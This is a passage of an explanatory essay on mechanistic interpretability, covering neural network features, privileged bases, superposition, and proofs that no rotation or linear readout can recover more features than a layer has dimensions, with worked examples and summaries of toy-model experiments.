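# Why no rotation of a neural network's activations may recover all its features, and what that means for reverse engineering

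## Neurons, features and changes of basis

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to reverse engineer trained neural networks by working out, from the numbers inside a network, what procedure it carries out. Nobody writes that procedure down in advance. A training program adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good. Explaining the procedure requires units, much as reading a computer program requires knowing its variables. The network's individual neurons are the obvious candidates, but many of them become active for several unrelated things. In some layers, good units lie at an angle to the neurons, and a suitable rotation of the coordinates lines up with them. But no rotation can give every property of the input its own coordinate in a layer that represents more properties than it has neurons.

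### Activations, weights and features

A neural network processes an input in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of m numbers called the activation vector h, where m is the layer's width, or dimension. Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. To compute the next layer's activations, the network multiplies h by a matrix of weights, which are numbers set during training, and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. We can also picture h as a point in a space with m axes, one for each neuron. These axes make up the neuron basis.

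A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French", but the term is hard to define precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers several definitions. If any function of the input counted as a feature, so would "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two features. Limiting features to concepts that people understand could exclude some chemical structure that nobody has yet understood but that a network might rely on to predict protein folding. The paper tentatively settles on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular. The definition matters here because a rotation only turns some mixtures into others. If every mixture were as good a feature as any other, no rotation would be better than another at recovering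 features.

Suppose, then, that some properties do have a better claim than their mixtures. How does a vector of activations represent them? The usual hypothesis is that each feature has a direction. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if there were one direction for gender and another for royalty. In general, if feature i has the value fᵢ on some input and its direction is wᵢ, the activation vector is

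h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

or h = Wf for short, where f lists the values of all d features and the matrix W has their directions as its columns. The features themselves may depend on the input in complicated ways. Only the step from feature values to activations is linear. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect this format: a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can pick up a feature that lies along a direction in one step, which it could not do if the feature had some more tangled encoding. This is a hypothesis about trained networks and not a theorem, and whether a given representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

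The simplest case has two neurons and two features. Let f₁ measure how French a text is and f₂ how much it is about cooking, where neither is ever negative. The first neuron holds f₁ and the second holds f₂, so w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and h = (f₁, f₂). Anyone can read this layer one neuron at a time.

### A rotation by 45 degrees

An orthogonal change of basis, or rotation for short, re-expresses the activations in new perpendicular axes of unit length. It keeps all lengths and all angles. (Mirror reflections do so too, and the term covers them here.) Turning every vector of the example anticlockwise by 45 degrees gives

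h′ = ( (f₁ − f₂)/√2 , (f₁ + f₂)/√2 ).

| Input | Original activations | Rotated activations |
|---|---|---|
| French, not about cooking | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| About cooking, not French | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| Somewhat French, somewhat about cooking | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Suppose training had produced the rotated version, so that a researcher sees only the numbers in the right-hand column. Both neurons depend on both features. The first rises with French and falls with cooking, while the second rises equally with both. A researcher who collected the texts that most activate the second neuron would find French newspaper articles next to English recipes and would have trouble saying what the neuron is for. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features, as this one does, is called polysemantic, and real networks contain many of them. *Geometry of Distributed Representations*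 (Bau, 2024), a set of class notes, uses the term "local representation" for the hypothesis that single neurons correspond to interpretable variables. It reports that some neurons do seem to encode specific concepts, but many others have no clear mapping to any.

But the rotation has lost no information. Adding the two rotated activations and dividing by √2 gives back f₁, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives back f₂. The two feature directions are still perpendicular unit vectors, but they no longer line up with the neurons' axes. Rotating the vectors back by 45 degrees restores the layer in which each neuron held one feature, so a change of basis is enough to remove the polysemanticity in this example.

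Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence about how many features a layer holds. The other standard explanation for them is superposition, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions. In that case there are more features than perpendicular axes, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis. But the rotated example has only two features in two dimensions, so its neurons are polysemantic without superposition. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, as in a word embedding, where it makes little sense to speak of neurons.

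### Which changes of basis leave the network intact

Changing the basis of a layer can mean either describing its activations in new coordinates, as the table does, or rewriting the weights so that the network runs in the new coordinates and still gives the same output on every input. The first is always possible, but the second may not be, depending on what the network does with the activation vector next.

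The basis of a word embedding can always be changed without affecting what the model computes. Suppose the next step multiplies the embedding h by a weight matrix V. If we multiply h by any invertible matrix M and replace V with V M⁻¹, the next step computes V M⁻¹ M h = V h, as before. Elhage and colleagues use this argument to explain what it means for a representation to have no privileged basis. The individual coordinates could have been quite different in a model that computes the same thing, so there is no reason to expect any of them to be meaningful.

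The same reasoning nearly applies to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer uses weight matrices to read from the stream and add its result to it. One can multiply the matrices that write to the stream by M and those that read from it by M⁻¹, and the changes cancel. But before a layer reads the stream, the model normalises the vector, rescaling it to a standard size. In the variant called RMSNorm, it divides by the square root of the average squared entry, which is the vector's length up to a constant factor. A rotation preserves lengths, so the changes still cancel, but stretching one axis changes the length by a factor that depends on the input. Doubling the first coordinate takes (3, 4), whose length is 5, to (6, 4), whose length is about 7.2, and takes (4, 3), also of length 5, to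 (8, 3), whose length is about 8.5. No fixed weight matrix can compensate for a divisor that changes by a different factor for each input, which is why rotations get more attention than invertible maps in general.

If a layer applies a ReLU to each coordinate, rotating the activations first can lose information. If the network rotates the vectors in the table before applying the ReLU, the text about cooking alone becomes (−1.41, 1.41), which the ReLU cuts to (0, 1.41). The text that is somewhat French and somewhat about cooking becomes (0, 1.41), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The original layer gave these two inputs different vectors, but the rotated layer gives them the same one, so no later weights can separate them.

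If applying an invertible matrix M before a ReLU always has the same effect as applying some matrix N after it, then M can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive constant. When every neuron's input is negative, the ReLU followed by N gives zero, so M can't turn an all-negative vector into one with a positive entry, and therefore M has no negative entries. When every input is positive, the ReLU changes nothing in either order, so N equals M. Now suppose some row of M mixes two neurons with positive coefficients a and b, and give those neurons the inputs 1 and −1 and all the others zero. Applying M first gives a − b for that row, or zero if a − b is negative, while applying the ReLU first gives a. These differ, so no row can mix two neurons, and because M is invertible, each row must use a different neuron. A comment under *Coordinate free interpretability theory*, a post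 on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the most familiar case, in which one layer of a ReLU network is scaled up by a constant factor and the next layer is scaled down by the same factor.

The neuron axes of a ReLU layer form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats them differently from other directions. Training can also privilege a basis. Rotating the layer's activations after the ReLU gives a valid description of them, and the next weights can undo the rotation. But the rotation cannot be moved back through the ReLU into the earlier weights, so the result is not an equivalent network with one ReLU for each new axis. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for axes that are privileged in this sense. They add that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with its axes but does not guarantee that they will. Indeed, researchers have found many polysemantic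 neurons in such layers.

### Privileged axes where theory predicts none

The coordinates of the residual stream are not quite arbitrary in practice, although the argument above implies that they should be. Tim Dettmers had found that certain coordinates of the stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* why these outliers sit on single coordinates. If the model's basis were arbitrary, a large feature would point in a random direction and contribute only about 1/√m of its size to each of the m coordinates. That would be roughly 1/36 in their own 200-million-parameter model, whose stream had 1,280 dimensions. But a typical layer of the model had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded their outlier threshold at some point.

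They also used a measure that needs no threshold. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and it equals 3 for the bell-shaped Gaussian. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent draws from a Gaussian, and sums of Gaussian variables are again Gaussian. So if every feature pointed in a random direction, the entries of an activation vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured values were far higher. When the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. (The test works in one direction only, since a value of 3 does not prove that the basis is arbitrary.)

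Normalisation was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, because the standard version subtracts the average of the coordinates and scales each coordinate separately, and both operations depend on the axes. Replacing it with a version that treats all orthonormal bases alike did not remove the outliers. Rotating the whole of this modified model after training barely changed its loss, so the trained network does not depend on its particular axes, even with the rounding errors of computer arithmetic. The most informative experiment put fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers during training. With one rotation shared by all layers, the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute and vanished from the stream itself. With a different rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream, only slight tails remained. Both models learned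 as well as the ordinary one.

Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute the residual stream's privileged axes to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and therefore depends on the axes in which the weights are written. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) introduces a general tool for measuring how unevenly activation vectors spread over different directions, and cautiously presents its results as evidence that networks tend to organise their activations around privileged axes. A privileged axis may still not be interpretable, since a coordinate can stand out for its huge values without representing anything a person would recognise.

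### The search for a sparse Jacobian

If the given axes are often unhelpful, one can search for better ones. Garrett Baker described one such attempt on LessWrong in 2022. He took a small network with three weight matrices and nonlinear steps between them, trained to classify the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, and looked for rotations that made its Jacobian sparse. Each entry of the Jacobian measures how much one output of a layer changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. If nearly all entries are zero, each input affects only a few outputs, and one can trace the computation along a small number of paths. Baker was judging a basis by how simply its coordinates interact rather than by whether a person can name them.

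The procedure starts at the pixels, which are already a sensible basis. It picks a rotation of the first layer's activations that makes their dependence on the pixels as sparse as possible, then a rotation of the next layer's activations relative to those, and so on. (One could also start from the output and work backwards.) To score a Jacobian, Baker summed −1/(|a| + 0.1) over its entries a and looked for the lowest total. An entry of exactly zero contributes −10, an entry of 0.1 contributes −5 and an entry of 1 only about −0.9, so true zeros lower the total much more than entries that are merely small. To search only over rotations, he took an arbitrary square matrix B, subtracted its transpose, and used the matrix exponential of the difference, which is always a rotation. He then optimized B by ordinary gradient descent. The early results were mixed. The search changed the middle layer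 drastically but found almost nothing to improve in the first and last layers, and for the last it returned the identity matrix, which means no rotation.

A Jacobian belongs to one input, and a rotation that makes it sparse there may not do so for other inputs, so one reader proposed looking for a single rotation that works for many inputs. The same reader proposed testing whether the new axes mean anything by finding the best rotation of a middle layer twice, once from its inputs and once from its effects on the next layer, and checking whether the two agree. Baker doubted that they would, since he had tried the most obvious method and had not derived it from any principle. Another reader asked whether the rotation merely moves the complexity out of the weights and into the rotation matrix. The answer in the thread was that one computes the rotation only once, and that a programmer who has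 a Python translation of some assembly code does not worry much about the work of translating it. That seems fair if one rotation works for all inputs, but not if each input needs its own, because the rotation then has to be computed again every time.

The most important objection concerned superposition. A commenter pointed out that if the network represents more features than it has neurons, no rotation can match neurons to features one to one, so searching for an interpretable basis may be futile. The commenter expected this situation because giving each feature its own neuron is wasteful when features rarely occur together. If two features are each present in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of one another, then both are present in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of inputs, or one in 400, and a shared neuron causes confusion only on those inputs. The thread mistakenly gives 0.00025, and the corrected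 figure weakens the argument a little but does not overturn it. When one of the features is present, the other is also present one time in twenty, so confusion is more common among the inputs that use the shared neuron.

A defender of the project replied that there would still be a basis in which the network "thinks", but it would not match human concepts. If dog heads and car fronts never appear together in the training images, and the network uses one quantity for both, the defender said, then they are the same thing for that network. On this view, the aim was to find the network's own elementary units and build a theory on them. It would be better if people could understand those units, but the aim did not require it.

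The commenter had good reason to reject the example, because a single number can encode two features that never occur together and still let a later layer recover both. If the network shifts the value far below zero for the first feature and far above zero for the second, the sign shows which feature is present, and removing the shift gives that feature's value. The commenter did not suggest that trained networks use this code, but a network that did would reliably distinguish dog heads from car fronts using one neuron for both. The defender then argued only that such a neuron stands for something with no short human description.

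The two came to see that they were partly talking past each other, because they meant different things by "basis". In linear algebra, a basis for m dimensions has exactly m members. The commenter meant a list of all the features, which might be far longer, and did not object to looking for other kinds of sparse description, such as an imagined larger network with one neuron for every feature. The appeal to the network's own units does answer the charge of futility, because a rotation can make the Jacobian sparser whether or not its axes are features. But it does not solve the counting problem. If later layers act on dog heads in one way and on car fronts in another, then these are two units for the network as well as for its human readers, and a layer that holds more such units than it has neurons has no basis with an axis for each of them.

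## Why a rotation cannot separate more features than there are dimensions

In a 2024 post on the difference between superposition and polysemanticity, Lawrence Chan gives the example of a layer with 10,000 dimensions. If the layer represents only 10 features, a researcher might hope to find a linear transformation that recovers them from the activations. But if it represents a million, no orthogonal transformation can recover them all, because there are more features than dimensions. Chan doesn't prove this, but a proof takes only a few lines, and a slightly longer argument rules out every linear transformation, not just orthogonal ones.

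### The proof for rotations

A rotation multiplies the activation vector h by an orthogonal matrix Q, a square matrix for which QᵀQ is the identity. Since h is a sum of feature directions, the rotation turns each of them in the same way:

Qh = f₁(Qw₁) + f₂(Qw₂) + … + f_d(Qw_d).

Say that a feature has a coordinate of its own if its rotated direction lies along one axis and every other rotated direction is perpendicular to that axis. Suppose that some rotation achieves this for all d features. The rotated directions then lie along d different axes, so any two of them have an inner product of zero. But a rotation leaves inner products as they were:

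(Qwᵢ)·(Qwⱼ) = wᵢᵀQᵀQwⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ.

If a rotation lines features up with the axes, their original directions must therefore have been perpendicular. A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a rotation can line up at most m features with the axes.

The limit of m follows from counting, since d features cannot each have their own coordinate when d exceeds m. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the pigeonhole principle to conclude that some neurons must then respond to several features. But a network doesn't need one feature per coordinate, because the next layer works with weighted sums of the activations. It needs each feature's value to be given by some weighted sum.

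### The proof for every linear readout

Let vᵢ be a list of m weights meant to read feature i, so that the readout is vᵢ·h. With these lists as the columns of a matrix V, the d readouts together are

Vᵀh = VᵀWf.

This equals f for all feature values only if VᵀW is the d by d identity matrix. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, and W has only m rows, so the rank of VᵀW is at most m. The identity matrix has rank d, so no choice of V works if d is greater than m.

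This argument does not require the readout vectors to be perpendicular or to have unit length, so stretching or shearing the space does not help. The same condition holds in signal processing, where the task is to recover source signals from sensors that each record a different mixture. Eriksson and Koivunen show in *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models* that a linear map can separate the sources only if the mixing matrix has full column rank, which is impossible with more sources than sensors.

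The proof assumes that the features vary freely, but it only needs each feature to occur alone on some input. Requiring a readout with no constant term to be correct on those inputs is enough to fix all d columns of VᵀW. An exact linear readout is therefore no easier to achieve for sparse features than for dense ones.

Features whose values depend on one another are a real exception. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that a linear decoder can recover all d features if their covariance matrix, the table of how their values vary together, has rank m or less. Take texts that contain only English, French and German, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the shares of the three languages, which add up to 1. Place three unit directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that any two have an inner product of −½. Then

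w₁·h = f₁ − ½(f₂ + f₃) = f₁ − ½(1 − f₁) = (3/2)f₁ − ½,

and the next layer recovers f₁ exactly by multiplying by 2/3 and adding 1/3. The other two features do interfere with the readout, but their contribution depends only on f₁, so it reinforces the signal. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. Two numbers are enough because any two shares determine the third. Even so, the plane has only two axes, and no basis gives each of the three languages its own. In ordinary text the covariance matrix has low rank only approximately, so a linear readout of this kind leaves some error.

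Having more features than dimensions also limits nonlinear readouts. W then has more columns than rows, so it maps some nonzero list of feature values n to zero, and f and f + n produce the same activation vector. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours, assigning red, green and blue to the same three directions at 120 degrees. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), gets the same vector as a medium salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3), and no decoder can tell them apart. If colours may contain at most two of the three components, salmon is excluded and the vector determines the colour. A nonlinear decoder can then recover the colour, but a linear one still can't, because no linear decoder can correctly recover all three of pure red, pure green and pure blue.

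### Perpendicular, oblique and dependent directions

A rotation can separate features only if there are no more of them than dimensions, but this condition is not sufficient. Whether a rotation can separate them also depends on the Gram matrix G = WᵀW, the d by d table of inner products between feature directions. A rotation replaces W with QW and leaves G unchanged. A general invertible matrix A replaces G with WᵀAᵀAW, which may have different entries. But if the feature directions are linearly dependent, they remain so after A is applied, so A cannot make a non-invertible Gram matrix invertible.

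| Feature directions | Gram matrix | Can a rotation separate them? | Can an invertible matrix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | Diagonal and invertible | Yes | Yes |
| Independent but oblique | Invertible but not diagonal | No | Yes |
| Dependent | Not invertible | No | No |

Two directions 60 degrees apart show what happens in the oblique case. Let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.866). Their inner product is 0.5 and stays 0.5 under every rotation, so they never lie along two perpendicular axes. The activations are

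h₁ = f₁ + 0.5f₂ and h₂ = 0.866f₂.

The inverse matrix nevertheless recovers both features:

f₁ = h₁ − 0.577h₂ and f₂ = 1.155h₂.

For instance, f = (2, 1) gives h = (2.5, 0.866), from which the formulas recover f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1. A rotation of this plane can isolate at most one of the two features. If one axis is perpendicular to w₂, it responds only to the first feature, at 87 per cent of full strength. The other axis then lies along w₂ and gives the mixture f₂ + 0.5f₁.

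The vectors that read the features, (1, −0.577) and (0, 1.155), differ from the directions that store them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls the first kind probe vectors (vᵢ) and the second representation vectors (wᵢ). In its example, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, but each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector, so both readouts are perfect. Exact reading needs vᵢ·wᵢ = 1 and vᵢ·wⱼ = 0, and neither condition requires wᵢ and wⱼ to be perpendicular. The angle between them matters when the vectors' lengths are limited. If all the vectors must have length 1, then vᵢ·wᵢ = 1 forces vᵢ and wᵢ to be equal, so the representation vectors must be perpendicular. In the plane, the probes for two unit directions at an angle θ have length 1/sin θ, which is 1.155 at 60 degrees but 5.8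 at 10 degrees, and any noise in the activations grows by the same factor.

With a spare dimension, a rotation can sometimes give each oblique feature a clean readout, although it still cannot line up the features' directions with the axes. Suppose that the same two directions lie in a layer with three neurons, and that neither uses the third. The axes (1, −0.577, 0.816)/√2 and (0, 1.155, 0.816)/√2 are perpendicular and have unit length. The first responds only to f₁ and the second only to f₂, each at 71 per cent of full strength, and the remaining coordinate mixes the two. Each feature still needs its own coordinate, so a rotation can separate at most m features.

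Researchers disagree about which rows of the table count as superposition. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al.) defines it as the case in which the Gram matrix WᵀW is not invertible, which covers only the bottom row. This definition works only if it is restricted to the features that the layer represents, because a feature that the layer does not store has a direction of zero, and that alone makes the Gram matrix non-invertible. One of the paper's small models receives 20 features, gives each of the five most important its own dimension and drops the other 15. Its Gram matrix has no inverse, even though no directions overlap.

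Prieto and colleagues require two things of a set of features: each must overlap with at least one other in the set, and a single decoder must recover all of them to a chosen accuracy. The pair at 60 degrees meets both conditions, even though an inverse matrix separates it completely. Five features in a plane would count under Elhage and colleagues' definition even if they were all active at once and no decoder could recover them, but Prieto and colleagues would exclude them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt Prieto and colleagues' definition and point out that a set can satisfy it without being larger than the layer's width. They therefore also measure the packing degree, which is the largest number of features that overlap and remain recoverable, divided by the number of dimensions. Overlap alone rules out separating the features only by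 rotation, but a packing degree above 1 rules out separating them by any change of basis, because the layer then holds more usable features than it has dimensions.

### Angles depend on the inner product

Unlike independence, perpendicularity depends on the inner product, which is the rule for measuring lengths and angles. The usual inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, but for any invertible matrix A, (Au)·(Av) is also a valid inner product. If A is the inverse matrix from the example, it sends the two directions at 60 degrees to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they are perpendicular under the new rule. Any set of independent directions is perpendicular under some inner product, but a dependent set never is, because nonzero perpendicular vectors are always independent.

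*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by the transformations that preserve them. Every invertible linear map preserves rank, span and linear dependence, but only rotations and uniform scaling preserve angles. This matters in practice because some parts of a transformer do not determine which inner product to use for measuring angles. An attention head, the component that moves information between positions in a text, compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by taking their inner products. In ordinary dot-product attention, one can multiply all the queries by any invertible matrix and all the keys by the inverse of its transpose without changing any of these products. The model still computes the same function, but the angles among the queries can change, so an angle measured there describes only one particular set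 of weights. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same freedom at the model's output, where the model takes the inner product of the final vector for a text with a vector for each possible next token. Transforming both sides in a matching way leaves all the output probabilities unchanged.

Some researchers use this freedom to choose an inner product under which unrelated concepts are perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product, which rescales the space by the inverse square root of the covariance of the token vectors. This rescaling, called whitening, tends to make the directions of concepts that can vary separately approximately perpendicular. Yao and colleagues cite Golechha and others, who object that near-perpendicular directions are common in high-dimensional spaces anyway and that whitening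 can itself produce them. If they are right, perpendicular concepts in a whitened space are weak evidence about how a model has organised its features. This objection does not affect the impossibility result, which depends on rank rather than angles.

### Five directions in a plane

The standard picture of features that outnumber dimensions is a regular pentagon, formed by five unit directions in a plane, each 72 degrees from the next. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that learn this arrangement in some conditions. If the first direction lies along the first axis, the five features have the following weights in the two coordinates.

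| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | 0.951 | 0.588 | −0.588 | −0.951 |

The first coordinate responds most strongly to feature 1 but also responds to other features. If only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the first coordinate is 0.309, the same as if only feature 1 were active with value 0.309. If features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, the first coordinate is 0.191, compared with 1 when feature 1 is active alone.

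Rotating the axes to another angle doesn't isolate a feature either. A coordinate is unaffected by a feature only if its axis is perpendicular to that feature's direction. No two of the five directions lie on the same line, so an axis can be perpendicular to at most one of them, and every coordinate mixes at least four features. The squares of a coordinate's five weights always add up to 2.5, and no single weight exceeds 1. So if the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, one feature accounts for at most 1/2.5, or 40 per cent, of the variance in any coordinate. Using axes that aren't perpendicular to each other doesn't help, because any weighted sum of the two coordinates still mixes at least four features.

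Nor does the variance of the activations favour any angle. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², the covariance matrix of h is

σ²WWᵀ = 2.5σ²I,

where I is the 2 by 2 identity matrix. The activations vary equally in every direction. Principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses perpendicular axes in order of their variance, then has nothing to go on, and chance variation in the sample decides which axes it returns. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the standard name "tight frame" for any set of directions for which WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity. For unit directions the multiple is d/m. A method that uses more than the covariance, such as independent component analysis (ICA), may still prefer some angles to others, but it too can return only two axes for the five features.

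### How much overlap is unavoidable

Five directions in a plane overlap heavily, but a language model has thousands of dimensions, and there the overlaps can be much smaller. A lower bound follows from the Gram matrix if all the feature directions have unit length. Its diagonal then consists of d ones, so its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain perpendicular directions, add up to d. At most m of them are nonzero, because G has rank at most m. The sum of their squares is smallest when these m eigenvalues are equal, at d/m each, and the sum is then d²/m. The same sum also equals the total of all the squared entries of G, of which the diagonal contributes d. The squared overlaps between different features must therefore satisfy

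Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m,

where the sum counts each pair in both orders. For the pentagon the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The pentagon meets it exactly, as every tight frame of unit directions does.

No average can exceed the largest of its terms. Dividing by the d(d − 1) ordered pairs and taking the square root thus gives the Welch bound on the largest overlap:

max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))).

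For five directions in a plane, the Welch bound is 0.61, but no arrangement reaches it. The bound applies to the size of each overlap, regardless of sign, so only the lines along which the directions lie matter. Five lines in a plane are spread furthest apart when neighbouring lines meet at 36 degrees, as they do in the pentagon, where the largest overlap is cos 36°, or 0.81. The pentagon therefore minimises the largest overlap as well as the total squared overlap. Three directions at 120 degrees meet the Welch bound exactly, at 0.5.

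With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.031, or an angle of 88 degrees, so the impossibility proof does not rule out nearly perpendicular directions. But a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least (d − m)/m on average, which is 99 here. If all the features varied equally and independently on every input, and the network read each one along its own direction, the variance of the interference would average at least 99 times that of the signal. Storing this many features is therefore useful only if few of them are active at once.

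The bound still holds when the probe vectors differ from the feature directions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the total squared cross-talk is at least d(d − m)/m for every linear readout that returns each feature at full strength, meaning vᵢ·wᵢ = 1. Without this condition, shrinking the probes could make the cross-talk arbitrarily small, but it would shrink the signal too. In the paper's tests on seven sets of random directions, the best readout of each set came within 0.05 per cent of the bound, so coming close to it is not evidence that training has found an especially good arrangement.

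A readout can trade signal strength for less interference, and the mean squared error takes both into account. Assume that the features have mean zero, are uncorrelated and have equal variance σ², and that the activations contain no noise. The expected squared error, added up over all the features, is then σ² times the sum of the squared entries of VᵀW − I. Since VᵀW has rank at most m, it can match the identity in at most m dimensions of the feature space, and Shi and colleagues give the resulting bound as

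error ≥ σ²(d − m).

In the pentagon, storing extra features does not lower the error of the best linear readout. Guessing zero for all five features gives an error of 5σ². Reading each feature along its own direction at full strength raises the error to 7.5σ², and multiplying those readouts by 0.4 lowers it to the minimum of 3σ². A layer that stored two features at right angles and dropped the other three would also have an error of 3σ². Elhage and colleagues likewise find that networks without a nonlinear step never benefit from representing more features than they have dimensions, and that when features differ in importance, such networks keep the m most important ones. The error bound assumes that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. It fails for the three language shares, which a linear readout recovers from a plane with no error, and it does not apply to nonlinear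 readouts.

### Using both halves of each axis

Adding a single ReLU step after the rotation can separate more than m features. As with the dog heads and car fronts, a network can store one feature on the positive half of a coordinate and another on the negative half. Elhage and colleagues write the smallest example as W = [1, −1], which puts two nonnegative features into one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. Applying a ReLU to h gives f₁ and applying one to −h gives f₂, as long as the two features are never active together. If both equal 1, they cancel, and the network cannot distinguish this input from one with neither feature.

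Shi and colleagues calculate how well this works for two features that are either 0 or 1 and occur independently with probability p. The ReLU readout is wrong only when both occur, which has probability p². It accounts for 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95 per cent when p is 0.05, while the best linear readout accounts for exactly half, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout's total expected squared error is 2p², or 0.005 when p is 0.05. A layer that stores one feature perfectly and always guesses zero for the other has an error of p, or 0.05. A researcher who tested the two-feature layer with only a linear probe might conclude that it stored both features badly.

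A layer with m neurons can hold m such pairs, one on each of m perpendicular lines. If the lines lie at an angle to the neurons' axes, a rotation aligns them, and a ReLU on each half of each axis then separates up to 2m features. This does not contradict the proof, because the step from m numbers to 2m is not linear and the next layer needs 2m neurons to hold the results. The method also works only if the two features in a pair do not occur together, and no rotation can make that true of the inputs.

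Some neurons in trained language models respond to different things with their positive and negative activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists one whose strongest positive activations occur on the English pronoun "it" and whose strongest negative ones occur on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A single word cannot be both, so the two responses would rarely if ever cancel. But these are only the neuron's most extreme examples, and they do not establish that later layers use its positive and negative activations as separate features.

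A plane's two axes have four halves, one for each feature in two opposed pairs. The pentagon has five features, so no rotation can give each one its own output, even with a ReLU applied to each half-axis.

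## How a small layer stores many features and reads them back

A layer loses information only if two possible inputs give the same activation vector, and it can avoid this without an axis for every feature. Call a feature active when its value is not zero, and suppose that at most k features are active on any input. If two different inputs, f and g, give the same activations, then W(f − g) = 0, where f − g has at most 2k nonzero entries. This is impossible if every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent, so the activations then determine every feature value, however many features there are. In the pentagon, any two directions are independent, so the layer's two numbers determine which feature is active, and its value, when only one is active. This can fail when two features are active, because w₂ + w₅ = 0.618w₁, so setting features 2 and 5 to 1 gives the same activations as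 setting feature 1 to 0.618.

Even when the activations determine the feature values, a later layer still has to compute those values. Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to test how well a single linear step and a ReLU can do this, and whether training produces arrangements that make it possible.

### The toy model

The features in the toy model are artificial, so there is no doubt about what they are. Each one is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The features are independent, and each has an importance Iᵢ. The network compresses the d feature values into m numbers, h = Wf, and computes an estimate of the original values:

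f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training adjusts W and the biases b to minimise Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², averaged over inputs. The bias lets the network output the average value of any feature it does not store, and a negative bias cuts off small false signals. The same matrix writes and reads the features, so it is clear which direction belongs to which feature. The results do not seem to depend on this choice. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite an analysis of a version with separate matrices, whose product still had equal diagonal entries and small off-diagonal entries that averaged zero.

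No ReLU acts on h itself, so this layer has no privileged basis. The researchers therefore studied the angles between feature directions rather than the individual coordinates.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features to store in 5 dimensions, and each feature was 30 per cent less important than the one before. Without the final ReLU, the network stored the five most important features at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were dense. As sparsity rose, the less important features began to share dimensions in opposed pairs, in which one direction is exactly the negative of the other, while the most important features kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions, some directions met at acute angles, and the biases became negative. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed the same pattern.

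When a two-dimensional layer was trained on five features that were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two opposed pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) adds a control in which the layer had as many dimensions as features. Every feature received its own dimension at all seven levels of sparsity (the share of the time each feature is zero), and the loss was close to zero. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74 per cent of the features shared dimensions once sparsity reached 30 per cent. With four or eight times as many, the shift to sharing came at a higher sparsity, about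 60 per cent. In this model, then, features share dimensions because there are too few for each to have its own.

### Why overlapping directions can lower the error

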